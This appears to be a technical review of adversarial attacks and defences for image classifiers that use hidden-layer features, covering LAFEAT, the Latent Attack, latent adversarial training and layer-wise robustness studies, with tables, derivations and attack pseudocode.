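A small example separates a weak sub-network from a weak classifier. Let the image be a single number x, which may change by up to 0.3. The first part of the network copies it into two hidden features, so h(x) = (x, x). Call these features u and v, and let the margin be u − v + 0.5. Starting from x = 0, the possibilities include:

| Change | u | v | Margin |
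|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise the image by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lower the image by 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Change the hidden features by (−0.3, +0.3) | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Changing the image moves u and v by the same amount, so the margin stays at 0.5 and the classifier is perfectly robust. An attack on the hidden features can move them apart and cause an error. Kumari and colleagues' rule would not prevent this. Changing the image by the full 0.3 shifts each feature by 0.3, so with a constant of proportionality of 1, the hidden limit would also be 0.3. The sub-network would fail the test even though no attack on the whole classifier can succeed.

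The Lipschitz constants differ in the same way. If we measure the size of a change by its largest entry, L_h is 1 and L_g is 2, but L_f is 0. Multiplying u − v by 1,000 would raise L_g to 2,000 and leave L_f at 0.

For a real network, define the reachable changes at a given layer as

R(x) = { h(x + μ) − h(x) : ‖μ‖∞ ≤ ε },

where μ is a change to the image. (The image must also keep valid pixel values.) An adversarial example exists exactly when some δ in R(x) makes g(h(x) + δ) give a wrong answer. Kumari and colleagues searched a box around h(x) instead, and that box also contains changes outside R(x).

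Real classifiers are less extreme than the example. Some harmful hidden changes must be reachable by perturbing the image, or PGD on the image would never succeed. Testers need to know whether PGD aimed at the output misses any of these reachable changes.

### The Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues designed the Latent Attack to find images that exploit weaknesses in a classifier's hidden layers. In each round, the attack finds target features by taking several steps of projected gradient descent on the hidden features. It then takes several signed gradient steps on the image to bring its hidden features closer to the target. The next round starts from the new image.

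| Dataset | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under the Latent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% (10 steps) | 47.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% (10 steps) | 22.87% |
| MNIST | 92.52% (100 steps) | 90.78% |

With 10,000 test images, the Latent Attack succeeded on five fewer CIFAR-10 images than PGD and on 14 more CIFAR-100 images. These results use whichever layer worked best, and the PGD runs were short and used the ordinary loss. If the classifier were easy to attack through its hidden layers, the Latent Attack should have clearly outperformed such a weak baseline.

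Kumari and colleagues' attack on hidden layers did better on MNIST, but attacks on the output can also improve on PGD there. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 90.57% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 88.56% under Square Attack, which lowered accuracy by about two points more without access to hidden layers. This may not be the network that Kumari and colleagues attacked, so the figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

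The Latent Attack worked best from layer 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and from layer 2 on CIFAR-10, although direct attacks on the features generally did more damage deeper in the network. The early layers may work better because their features still closely resemble the image, so an attacker has a good chance of finding an image that produces the target features. Target features in deeper layers may be more harmful but also harder to match.

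The Latent Attack might have failed because it tries to reproduce all the target features, including many that don't affect the classification. LAFEAT skips this step and directly takes the gradient of its hidden-layer loss with respect to the image. The results in the table are therefore evidence against one way of using hidden features, and a better method might still gain something from them.

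### Does strengthening the hidden layers help?

If weak hidden layers limit a classifier's robustness, strengthening them should make the whole classifier harder to attack. Kumari and colleagues tested this with latent adversarial training, which briefly fine-tunes an adversarially trained network. Each step updates the network on a weighted sum of two losses, one on PGD-altered images and one on PGD-altered hidden features from a chosen layer. The best CIFAR-10 setting weighted the image loss at 0.2 and the hidden-feature loss at 0.8.

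Two passes through the CIFAR-10 training data raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 47.12% to 53.84%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%. As controls, Kumari and colleagues continued ordinary adversarial training on one copy of the network and added random Gaussian noise to the hidden features of another. Under 100 steps of PGD, the robust accuracies were:

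| Dataset | More adversarial training | Random noise in the features | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

The controls rule out extra training time and noise alone as explanations. The results for different layers also support Kumari and colleagues' explanation. On CIFAR-10, the benefit grew as they perturbed deeper layers and then shrank near the output, and the weakness of the sub-networks followed a similar pattern. Perturbing the eleventh layer worked best. Choosing at random among four layers at each step worked almost as well, with a robust accuracy of 53.50%.

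Much of the gain remained under a stronger attack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network and measured 49.12% accuracy, about four points below the original 53.04%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had only ordinary adversarial training, fell three points to 44.04%. The two networks were about five points apart, compared with almost seven in the 100-step PGD test. This difference only estimates the gain, because Kumari and colleagues may have started from a different network than Mądry and colleagues' one.

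Five points is a useful improvement, but other networks have achieved as much without hidden-layer training. The network from Kumari and colleagues ranks 76th on RobustBench. A ResNet-50 from the Robustness software library, which had ordinary adversarial training on altered images, ranks one place higher with 49.25%.

Latent adversarial training could also help for a reason that has little to do with reachable weaknesses. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, work out what a small hidden perturbation does to the training loss. For a change δ to the features h,

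L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + ∇ₕL · δ.

If each feature moves by η in the direction that raises the loss, then δ = η · sign(∇ₕL), and the added term becomes η · ‖∇ₕL‖₁, which is η times the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the features. Training on the perturbed features therefore penalises steep slopes at that layer.

The gradient at the image is J_hᵀ · ∇ₕL, so shrinking the gradient at the hidden layer tends to shrink the gradient at the image too. This can make the classifier more robust even if no permitted image could produce the hidden perturbations used in training. This mechanism would also explain why random noise didn't help. Noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so to a first approximation its effect averages out.

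However, the penalty can't fully explain the gain that Kumari and colleagues found. When they perturbed the hidden features with a single signed step, as in Park and Lee's derivation, robust accuracy reached only 48.83%, compared with 53.84% for several PGD steps. The derivation's approximation applies to small changes, and it evidently leaves out something that the network learned from the stronger perturbations.

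Adversarial training with one gradient step per image takes little compute, but the network can suddenly lose its robustness partway through, because one step is a good attack only where the loss is nearly linear. To keep the loss closer to linear, Park and Lee perturb the image and two hidden layers together, using gradients that a single backward pass already provides. Their networks outperformed those trained with most other fast methods under AutoAttack and under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

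In the LAFEAT paper, Yu and colleagues tried another way of strengthening the hidden layers. They trained two networks with the same architecture, using ordinary adversarial training with seven PGD steps. In one, they also attached a small classifier to the output of each residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) and trained these classifiers adversarially along with the network.

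| Network | Unaltered images | 100-step PGD | LAFEAT, output only | LAFEAT with hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.56% | 47.06% | 41.21% | 41.05% |
| With classifiers on the hidden layers | 83.53% | 47.17% | 41.50% | 41.26% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more robust hidden features make the whole model more robust, but their figures barely support this. Robust accuracy rose by 0.11 to 0.29 percentage points, or 11 to 29 images out of 10,000, and they compared only one network of each kind. Two runs of the same training recipe can easily differ by that much. Accuracy on unaltered images improved more clearly, by four points. Under the full LAFEAT attack, the network with hidden classifiers kept a slightly smaller share of the images it had originally classified correctly, 49.4% against 51.6% for the other network.

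Yu and colleagues added classifiers to ordinary adversarial training on images, so the hidden layers were exposed only to changes that altering an image could produce. Kumari and colleagues altered the features directly and obtained a much larger gain. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main limit on these classifiers was hidden weaknesses that altered images could reach. But the experiments used different networks and training schedules, and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

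### Which layers make a classifier robust?

Another way to locate the weakness is to retrain part of a network and see whether its robustness changes. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, did this with four networks from the ResNet and VGG families. They divided each network into six modules and trained it either ordinarily or adversarially, then erased some of the modules and retrained those with the other method, leaving the rest unchanged.

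On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the early modules of an ordinary network made it robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network on unaltered images removed its robustness and hardly changed its ordinary accuracy. In a test of every combination of modules in one network, none was robust without adversarially trained early modules. In a layer-by-layer version of the experiment, the benefit levelled off after the first seven layers of an 18-layer network. The first layer contributed most, but no single layer accounted for the effect.

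Siddiqui and Breuel retrained only the early modules, leaving the late ones with weights from ordinary training without adversarial examples. The whole network still became robust. This result bears directly on the weak sub-networks that Kumari and colleagues found, because a late sub-network evidently doesn't need to resist arbitrary changes to its input if the early layers prevent an attacker from producing the harmful ones.

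On the larger images of ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the middle modules mattered as well as the early ones. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that the early modules of these networks contain too few of the parameters to provide robustness on their own. They trained the ImageNet networks with a fast single-step method and tested all their networks with 200-step PGD, so the results are better evidence about the relative importance of layers than about absolute robustness.

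Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the hidden features of unaltered and adversarial images by projecting them onto two dimensions. In an ordinary network, the two groups already differed after the first module and hardly overlapped after the last. In an adversarially trained network, they overlapped closely. They infer that attacks that still succeed on such a network probably turn one normal-looking set of features into another, whereas PGD on hidden features can create combinations that no image produces. But such a projection can hide differences, so the overlap doesn't prove that the features are indistinguishable.

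In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a very different network, CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it with written descriptions. They replaced standard CLIP's modules, from the input onwards, with those of an adversarially fine-tuned version called FARE. After each replacement they ran AutoAttack, with a limit of 4/255, on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. The standard model's robust accuracy was 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into features, raised it to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention module of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little. On a dataset of flowers that FARE had not seen during fine-tuning, replacing more of the deeper layers gradually reduced both robust and ordinary accuracy.

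Nie and colleagues also examined what the early layers had learned. The new embedding layer amplifies broad shapes and suppresses fine detail, where much of an adversarial change lies. The output of the first attention module depends much less on the particular image than it does in standard CLIP. The module's output for a plain white picture had an average similarity of 0.95 to its outputs for 500 random images, where 1 would mean the same direction, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Both differences limit how an attacker can alter the hidden layers' outputs, and most of the later layers can then stay as they were.

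Studies of other models also suggest that the weakness lies in the early layers, or at least outside the final one. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) found that neutralising an attack's effects in a vision transformer's first layer restores high accuracy, while neutralising them only in late layers leaves accuracy near zero. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) traced 93.27% of the errors that PGD caused in an undefended ResNet-18 to the encoder, which computes the features, and the rest to the final classification layer. The encoder contains nearly all of the network, so this result gives little indication of which layers within it are weakest.

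Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, rank layers by how far an attack moves their features relative to the features' original size:

‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.

In four networks with standard training, the most affected layer was always among the first three. This measure counts only changes in a layer's output that an image can produce, but it doesn't account for whether they alter the network's answer. Khalooei and colleagues then penalised these changes during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, robust accuracy rose from 72.21% to 73.35% on one network and from 47.11% to 48.17% on another. They tested these networks only with the one-step attack, which is too weak to show whether gains of about a point are real.

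*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) perturbs a network's weights instead of its features. It changes one layer's weights by up to a tenth of their overall size, in the most harmful direction, and measures how much the loss on adversarial images rises. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a layer near the output, in the last of the four main stages, was critical, while one in the second stage was nearly redundant. Retraining the redundant layer on unaltered images improved ordinary accuracy without reducing robustness. An attacker can't change the weights, so a layer that is critical in this sense need not be a good one to attack.

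## How does a layer-aware attack work?

Kumari and colleagues perturbed hidden features directly, which could create features that no permitted image produces. LAFEAT avoids this problem by changing only the image and using the hidden features to decide how to change it. This requires a loss that depends on those features, but a layer's features aren't right or wrong in themselves. Yu and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary classifier to predict the image's class from one layer's features, and attack that classifier along with the model.

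### Attacking a single layer

The experiment behind LAFEAT uses the auxiliary classifier alone. Let h(x) be the hidden features after one residual block and a(h) the auxiliary classifier's logits. The attacker runs PGD on the image as usual but maximises

L(a(h(x′)), y).

The calculation leaves out everything after the chosen block. The attacker then runs the finished image through the unmodified model and checks whether the model misclassifies it.

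Yu and colleagues ran this attack for 100 steps on seven published defences: neural level sets, feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial learning, manifold regularisation, prototype conformity loss and stylised adversarial defence. They attacked each of the last seven residual blocks in turn and plotted the model's accuracy for each, with ordinary PGD on the output for comparison. To their surprise, images made by attacking an early block often fooled the whole model too. They suggest that the loss can be flat around an image even where the hidden features are not. The chain rule allows this because the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is J_hᵀ · ∇ₕL, which can be close to zero when ∇ₕL is, even if the features respond strongly to the image.

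Ordinary PGD is a weak baseline on these models, though. On neural level sets and adversarial interpolation, better attacks on the output alone also lowered robust accuracy far below what PGD found. Attacking through a hidden block changes the loss as well as the layer, because a newly trained classifier replaces the model's own final layers. The experiment therefore shows that PGD missed errors on these models, but not whether an attacker needs the hidden layers to find them.

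Yu and colleagues also examined how an attack's effects spread through a network. They attacked the 17th convolutional layer of a normally trained wide residual network for ten steps, then compared the activations for unaltered and attacked pictures of aeroplanes in six layers between the first and the 31st. The differences grew with depth, and the network misclassified the attacked pictures. This fits their intuition that deep layers can't assemble correct objects from incorrectly extracted textures. But the network had no defence, and ordinary PGD also defeats such networks almost completely, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism without showing any advantage over PGD.

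### Training the auxiliary classifier

LAFEAT's auxiliary classifier is about as simple as a classifier can be:

a(h) = W · pool(h) + b.

The pooling step averages each channel over all its positions, and W and b turn the averages into one logit per class. If a block outputs 640 channels of 8 by 8 values, pooling leaves 640 numbers. With ten classes, W and b together contain 6,410 numbers to train. Yu and colleagues report that the added layers had an overhead of at most 0.008% for every model they tested.

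The attacker trains one such classifier for each block by minimising cross-entropy until it stops improving. The code release, *LAFEAT attack* by Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), does this for 100 passes through the data on the TRADES model. Throughout training, the attacker keeps the defended model's weights and normalisation statistics fixed and switches off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. Otherwise the attacker would be testing a different network. Yu and colleagues trained the classifiers on the model's training images, but found that using the images under attack instead made little difference.

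Because a is linear in the pooled features, raising any value in channel c of the 8-by-8 example changes class j's logit by W_jc/64 times that amount, for every image and at every position. In the defended model, hidden features affect the output logits through the remaining blocks, whose units switch on and off as the image changes, so the effect of the same increase can vary with the image and position.

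### Mixing the hidden and output logits

Ideally, an attacker would combine the logits from every layer and optimise their weights together with the loss and the step sizes, but Yu and colleagues consider this infeasible. Instead they try one block at a time, giving its logits and the output's logits equal weight, and keep the block that works best across the test images. In most models this was the penultimate residual block, so they suggest that an attacker can skip the search and use that block. The exception they mention is prototype conformity loss, where the sixth block from the end was weakest.

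Let z_o be the defended model's logits, z_h the auxiliary classifier's logits, and m_o and m_h their margins. Let β be the weight on the hidden layer. (The paper's equations use β in this sense, but its algorithm uses it for the weight on the output.) LAFEAT forms the mixture

z = (1 − β) · z_o/m_o + β · z_h/m_h

and maximises the cross-entropy L(z, y).

Dividing by the margin puts the two classifiers on the same scale. In each scaled set of logits, the true class is exactly 1 above the next highest class, so inflated logits can't outweigh the hidden term. The scaling also avoids the rounding errors that affect plain cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues prefer this surrogate loss to the plain margin partly because every class still contributes to it. With β = 0 and T = 1, it is the same loss that Yu and Xu later called MIFPE.

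As in MIFPE, the attacker must treat the margins as constants when taking the gradient. Otherwise, the gap between the true class and its nearest rival would be 1 for every image, and the loss could not measure any progress towards closing it. With only two classes, the gradient would be exactly zero.

LAFEAT drops the hidden term whenever the auxiliary classifier already misclassifies the image. Yu and colleagues do this to focus the attack on the defended model, but the scaling also makes it necessary. Dividing by a negative margin reverses the order of the logits, so the hidden term would push the image back towards the true class. The attack checks the auxiliary classifier's prediction at every step and restores the hidden term if the prediction becomes correct again.

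In the same formula, the hidden term's gradient has a factor of β/m_h, which grows as the auxiliary classifier gets closer to an error, so the term is strongest just before it disappears. LAFEAT therefore tends to finish fooling an auxiliary classifier that is nearly fooled, and then attacks only the output.

### The whole attack

One run of LAFEAT, with the margins as defined above and Π the projection used in PGD, goes as follows:

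```
x₀ ← Π(x + random noise)        (the noise is optional)
x₋₁ ← x₀,  μ ← x₀
for i = 0, 1, ..., I − 1:
    z_o ← f(xᵢ),  z_h ← a(h(xᵢ))
    m_o ← margin of z_o,  m_h ← margin of z_h
    if m_o ≤ 0: return xᵢ       (the model is wrong)
    if m_h > 0:
        z ← (1 − β)·z_o/m_o + β·z_h/m_h
    else:
        z ← z_o/m_o
    s ← sign of the gradient of L(z, y) at xᵢ
    α ← 2ε(1 − i/I)
    μ ← Π(μ + α·s)
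    xᵢ₊₁ ← Π(xᵢ + ν(μ − xᵢ) + (1 − ν)(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁))
return x_I
```

The step size α starts at twice the perturbation limit, as in Auto-PGD, but then decreases linearly towards zero. The attack adds momentum by keeping two images, μ and the adversarial image itself. At each iteration, μ takes the full signed step. Yu and colleagues set ν to 0.75, so the adversarial image then moves three quarters of the way towards μ and repeats one quarter of its own previous movement.

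(The printed algorithm starts μ at zero instead of at x₀. Taken literally, this makes the first step darken nearly every pixel regardless of the gradient, because the projection moves an all-black image to the dark edge of the permitted range.)

The best β differs between defences, so the attacker repeats the run with several values and keeps any successful result. Yu and colleagues start with 0.5, hoping it will succeed on most images, and try the other values only on the images where it fails. One version of the attack uses values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, so it includes a whole-model attack (β = 0).

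To this they can add a separate run for each wrong class k, using the loss

L_k = −L(z, k).

Raising L_k lowers the cross-entropy for class k, which moves the image towards that class. As with Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack, this helps when the attack can't push the image into the nearest competing class but can push it into another. For each of six values of β, the attack makes one untargeted and nine targeted runs of 100 steps each, so an image that withstands every run takes 6,000 steps.

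Yu and colleagues' code clips the finished images again before the final test, because rounding errors could otherwise leave some pixel values slightly outside the limit.

### One update worked out

Suppose there are three classes and class 1 is correct. With β = 0.5, the logits might be:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Auxiliary classifier | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
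| Output, scaled | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Auxiliary classifier, scaled | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture assigns probabilities of 0.671, 0.247 and 0.082 to the three classes. The cross-entropy therefore rises by 0.329 per unit decrease in the mixture's first logit, and by 0.247 and 0.082 per unit increase in its second and third logits.

Now take one number in the image. Suppose that raising it by one unit raises the output logits by 2, 1 and 0, and the auxiliary logits by 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The output logits enter the mixture with a factor of 0.5/10 = 0.05, so their contribution to the slope of the loss is

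0.05 × (−0.329 × 2 + 0.247 × 1) ≈ −0.021.

The auxiliary logits enter with a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and contribute

1 × (−0.329 × 0.1 + 0.247 × 0.3) ≈ 0.041.

The total is about +0.021, so LAFEAT raises the number. An attack with β = 0 would lower the number, because raising it helps the true class more than the rival class at the output.

On the scale from 0 to 255, α is 16 at the first of 100 steps with no random start. If the number starts at 100, the full step takes μ to 116, and the projection brings it back to 108. The image moves three quarters of the way to μ, reaching 106. If the sign is the same at the next step, μ stays at 108. The image then moves 0.75 × 2 towards μ and another 0.25 × 6 through momentum. This would take it to 109, but the projection limits it to 108.

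The order of scaling and mixing matters here. The paper's equations mix the raw logits and then divide the mixture by its own margin, while its algorithm scales each set of logits separately before mixing. Under the equations, both sets of slopes would be multiplied by the same factor, so the output's larger slopes would outweigh the other set and the attack would lower the number.

### Why a hidden term might help

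The auxiliary classifier's gradient with respect to the image differs from the output's only in the factor ∇ₕL, which is backpropagated through the auxiliary classifier a instead of the later layers g. If g returns a gradient that is zero or points the wrong way, a can still supply a usable one. It can't help if the problem is in an earlier layer, because both gradients pass through J_h. An auxiliary classifier on the penultimate block bypasses only the last block and the output layer. So if this explains LAFEAT's gains, the gradients of most defended models must go wrong in those layers. That is quite plausible for defences that inflate or flatten the logits, but it is a narrower fault than weak hidden layers in general.

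A new classifier also lacks the peculiarities that the defence's training gave the original one. For instance, label smoothing evens out the wrong classes' logits. Training an auxiliary classifier with ordinary cross-entropy does not encourage this, although the classifier still depends on features that the defence shaped. If this is the main benefit, an attacker should get much of it by training a new linear classifier on the same features that the output layer takes as input, without using earlier layers.

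The hidden-layer term may instead help just by changing the search path. Each β gives a different path through the permitted range, and some paths reach errors that others miss. The attack switches from a mixed loss to the output loss once the auxiliary classifier fails. Margin decomposition similarly starts with a partial objective and finishes with the full one. If this explanation is right, almost any reasonable second objective would help, including another loss at the output.

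These explanations aren't exclusive, and the single-layer experiment can't separate them, because it changes the route, the classifier and the path all at once.

The hidden term can also weaken the attack. An auxiliary classifier learns to use whatever features predict the class, whether or not the later layers use them. Suppose either of two hidden features, u and v, is enough to tell the classes apart, but the defended model's later layers use only v. If the auxiliary classifier relies on u, following its gradient alters u and leaves the model's answer unchanged. Under the l-infinity limit, each pixel value can move in only one direction at a time, so a value raised to alter u can't also be lowered to alter v. This is one reason to include β = 0 in the search.

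### Matching and disrupting features

Attacks on hidden features are older than LAFEAT. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one image, the source, so that its features at a chosen layer resembled those of a different image, the guide. Writing x_s and x_g for the two images, they solved

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ < δ.

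The class label doesn't appear in this objective. Even so, when Sabour and colleagues used a late layer of a network called CaffeNet and limited pixel changes to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, none of 100 altered images kept the source's label, and 95 received the guide's. On several other networks, the share was between 97% and 100%. For layers near the input, they had to allow larger changes.

The researchers were more interested in the features than in the wrong answers. The altered images' features looked typical of the guide's class by several statistical measures, so the attack had not just produced strange features that never occur in practice. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same squared distance but lets the attacker specify any target features, whether or not they come from a real image. The Latent Attack of Kumari and colleagues also belongs to this family, with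 a target chosen to make the later layers fail.

Matching features is a hard way to cause an error, as the Latent Attack's results suggested. The networks that Sabour and colleagues attacked had no defence, so small changes to the image could move the features a long way. In a defended model, such changes move the features much less. LAFEAT only needs the auxiliary classifier to score some wrong class above the correct one, which many different sets of features can achieve.

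Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, do without both a target and a classifier. Their Feature Disruptive Attack assumes that the strongest activations in each layer support the network's current answer. At each position in a layer, it takes the mean activation over all channels of the unaltered image and divides the activations into those above the mean, S, and those below it, R. It then maximises

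Σ over layers of [ log ‖h_R(x′)‖₂ − log ‖h_S(x′)‖₂ ],

which strengthens what was weak and weakens what was strong throughout the network.

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the feature attack after noticing that ordinary attacks leave much of the original image's information in a network's deep features. When they reconstructed images from the deep features of PGD examples, the results looked much like reconstructions from the unaltered images, even though the network's predictions had changed. Whether an attack disrupts these features matters for systems that reuse them. The team made adversarial images using only an ImageNet classifier, then gave them to a captioning program built on a fine-tuned copy of that classifier. The program's score for agreement with human captions fell from 103 to 48 under PGD and to 5 under the feature attack, close to the score of 3 for an image of pure noise.

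Damaging the features more doesn't necessarily produce more wrong answers. The following figures give the share of ImageNet pictures whose predicted class changed after five steps:

| Network | Limit | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 4/255 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 97.80% |
| PNASNet, undefended | 4/255 | 92.60% | 92.40% | 99.00% |
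| Adversarial logit pairing | 8/255 | 85.04% | 87.15% | 80.02% |

Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results on PNASNet, a very deep network, to vanishing gradients. If they are right, losses placed along the network supply a gradient there that the output can't. On the model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, both forms of PGD beat the feature attack, and they did so again with ten steps and twice the limit. The feature attack beat PGD on networks with two other kinds of adversarial training, so it isn't weaker on all defended models. But it has no information about which features would change the answer, while LAFEAT gets that information from its auxiliary classifier.

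The Feature Disruptive Attack also tends to cause predictions further from the correct label. On the logit-pairing model at 8/255, the label predicted after the attack had ranked about 119th on average before it, compared with 11th under PGD with the margin. This difference doesn't affect robust accuracy, because mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a lorry.

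### Attacks meant to transfer

Many other attacks use hidden layers to help adversarial images made on one network fool another. An attacker without access to a model's weights can build adversarial images on their own network, called the source network, and hope that they also fool the target. These images often fail on other networks because they exploit quirks of the source network. Intermediate-level attacks try to make them transfer better by choosing changes to the image based on how they affect the source network's hidden features.

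Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an adversarial image x_adv that another attack has already produced. They record how it shifted the features of one layer and look for a new image that shifts them further in the same direction, by maximising

(h(x′) − h(x)) · (h(x_adv) − h(x)).

This dot product grows when the new shift is larger and when it lines up better with the old one. The attacker accepts a less exact match in direction to get a larger shift, because the limit on the image doesn't directly restrict the shift's size.

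The following figures are the accuracies that undefended CIFAR-10 networks kept under attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the source model and compared 20 steps of a signed-gradient attack on its output with 10 such steps followed by 10 steps on a hidden layer.

| Network | Output only | Output, then hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
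| ResNet18 (the source) | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% |

The hidden layer made the attack much stronger on the three networks whose weights the attacker hadn't used, but weaker on the one whose weights they had. Anyone testing a defended model with full access uses that model's own weights, so success at transferring to other networks is no reason to expect better results in such a test.

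Later attacks pursue the same goal with different objective functions. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) builds on the observation that larger disturbances in the middle layers generally transfer better, and replaces the single direction with a range of feature differences. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues point out that the final disturbance inevitably drifts away from the direction fixed in the first stage, which can weaken the attack. They instead search for a strong direction and a large disturbance in a single stage.

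The intermediate-level attack can also beat its baseline on the source network if the attacker chooses the layer for that purpose. On ResNet18, this lowers the remaining accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 3.3% for the output attack. The best layer for this was the last block or a later layer in all four source networks. In SENet18 and DenseNet121, it was the logit layer, where the objective uses only the output and the attack is therefore a whole-model attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the attack does better on the source network because its loss is simpler and easier to optimise.

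## How much do hidden layers add to a good attack on the output?

LAFEAT finds many errors that ordinary PGD misses, but its use of a hidden layer may not explain all of that gain. It also rescales the logits, shrinks its steps, adds momentum and targets each wrong class in turn, and an attacker can do all of this using only the output. Comparing LAFEAT with a strong whole-model attack therefore gives a better estimate of how much the hidden layer adds than comparing it with PGD.

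### LAFEAT against AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 published defences for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. Their PGD baseline took 100 steps of 2/255 on the cross-entropy loss. They copied AutoAttack's scores from its public results page. The table below gives robust accuracies for TRADES and for the seven defences in their single-layer experiment. The LAFEAT scores come from the 6,000-step version.

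| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | AutoAttack's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 98% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 99% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 97% |
| Neural level sets | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% | 99% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 97% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 59.93% | 34.22% | 33.39% | 97% |
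| Prototype conformity loss | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.06% | 99% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 96% |

The last column is the part of the fall from PGD's score to LAFEAT's that AutoAttack achieves without hidden features. For feature scattering it is

(69.01 − 36.64) / (69.01 − 36.02) = 32.37 / 32.99 ≈ 98%.

(For manifold regularisation and stylised adversarial defence, the PGD score is identical to the one that the defence's creators reported, so Yu and colleagues may have copied it. A few points either way would hardly change the shares.)

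AutoAttack accounts for at least 96% of the fall in accuracy on every defence in the table. PGD had made seven of these models look far more robust than they were, as LAFEAT's single-layer experiment suggested, but showing this didn't require attacking hidden layers, and often one part of AutoAttack was enough. Yu and colleagues also ran FAB, the part that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, on its own for 100 steps. It lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all 24 defences, to 43.42% on feature scattering and 40.98% on neural level sets.

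LAFEAT still reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 24 defences. On 12 of the CIFAR-10 defences, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.16 percentage points, or 6 to 16 images out of 10,000. On the other eight CIFAR-10 defences, it ranged from 0.22 to 2.26 points, with the largest difference on stylised adversarial defence. On CIFAR-100, it was never more than 0.17 points.

The share of the fall in accuracy understates LAFEAT's advantage on models where few images survive attack. LAFEAT fooled the stylised adversarial defence model on at least a sixth of the images that AutoAttack had counted as robust, and the manifold regularisation model on at least five sixths. AutoAttack had already shown that both defences were weak, but it missed these remaining errors.

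Yu and colleagues also ran a longer version of LAFEAT, with ten values of β and 1,000 steps per run. It took up to 100,000 steps per image instead of 6,000 but lowered no score by more than a further 0.10 points, so the shorter version had evidently found nearly all the weaknesses LAFEAT could find.

### Another strong attack on the output

Some attacks on the output are stronger than AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues built an ensemble that replaces two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of margin decomposition. They didn't test LAFEAT, but six of their networks appear to be ones that Yu and colleagues also attacked. The networks' accuracies on unaltered images are identical in the two papers, and their AutoAttack scores differ by at most 0.03 points.

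| Defence | AutoAttack | Margin decomposition ensemble | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 36.65% | 36.25% | 36.02% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 34.19% | 33.84% | 33.39% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 36.46% | 36.55% | 35.24% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.05% | 60.00% | 59.97% |
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 59.56% | 59.53% | 59.42% |
| Pre-training | 54.91% | 54.86% | 54.80% |

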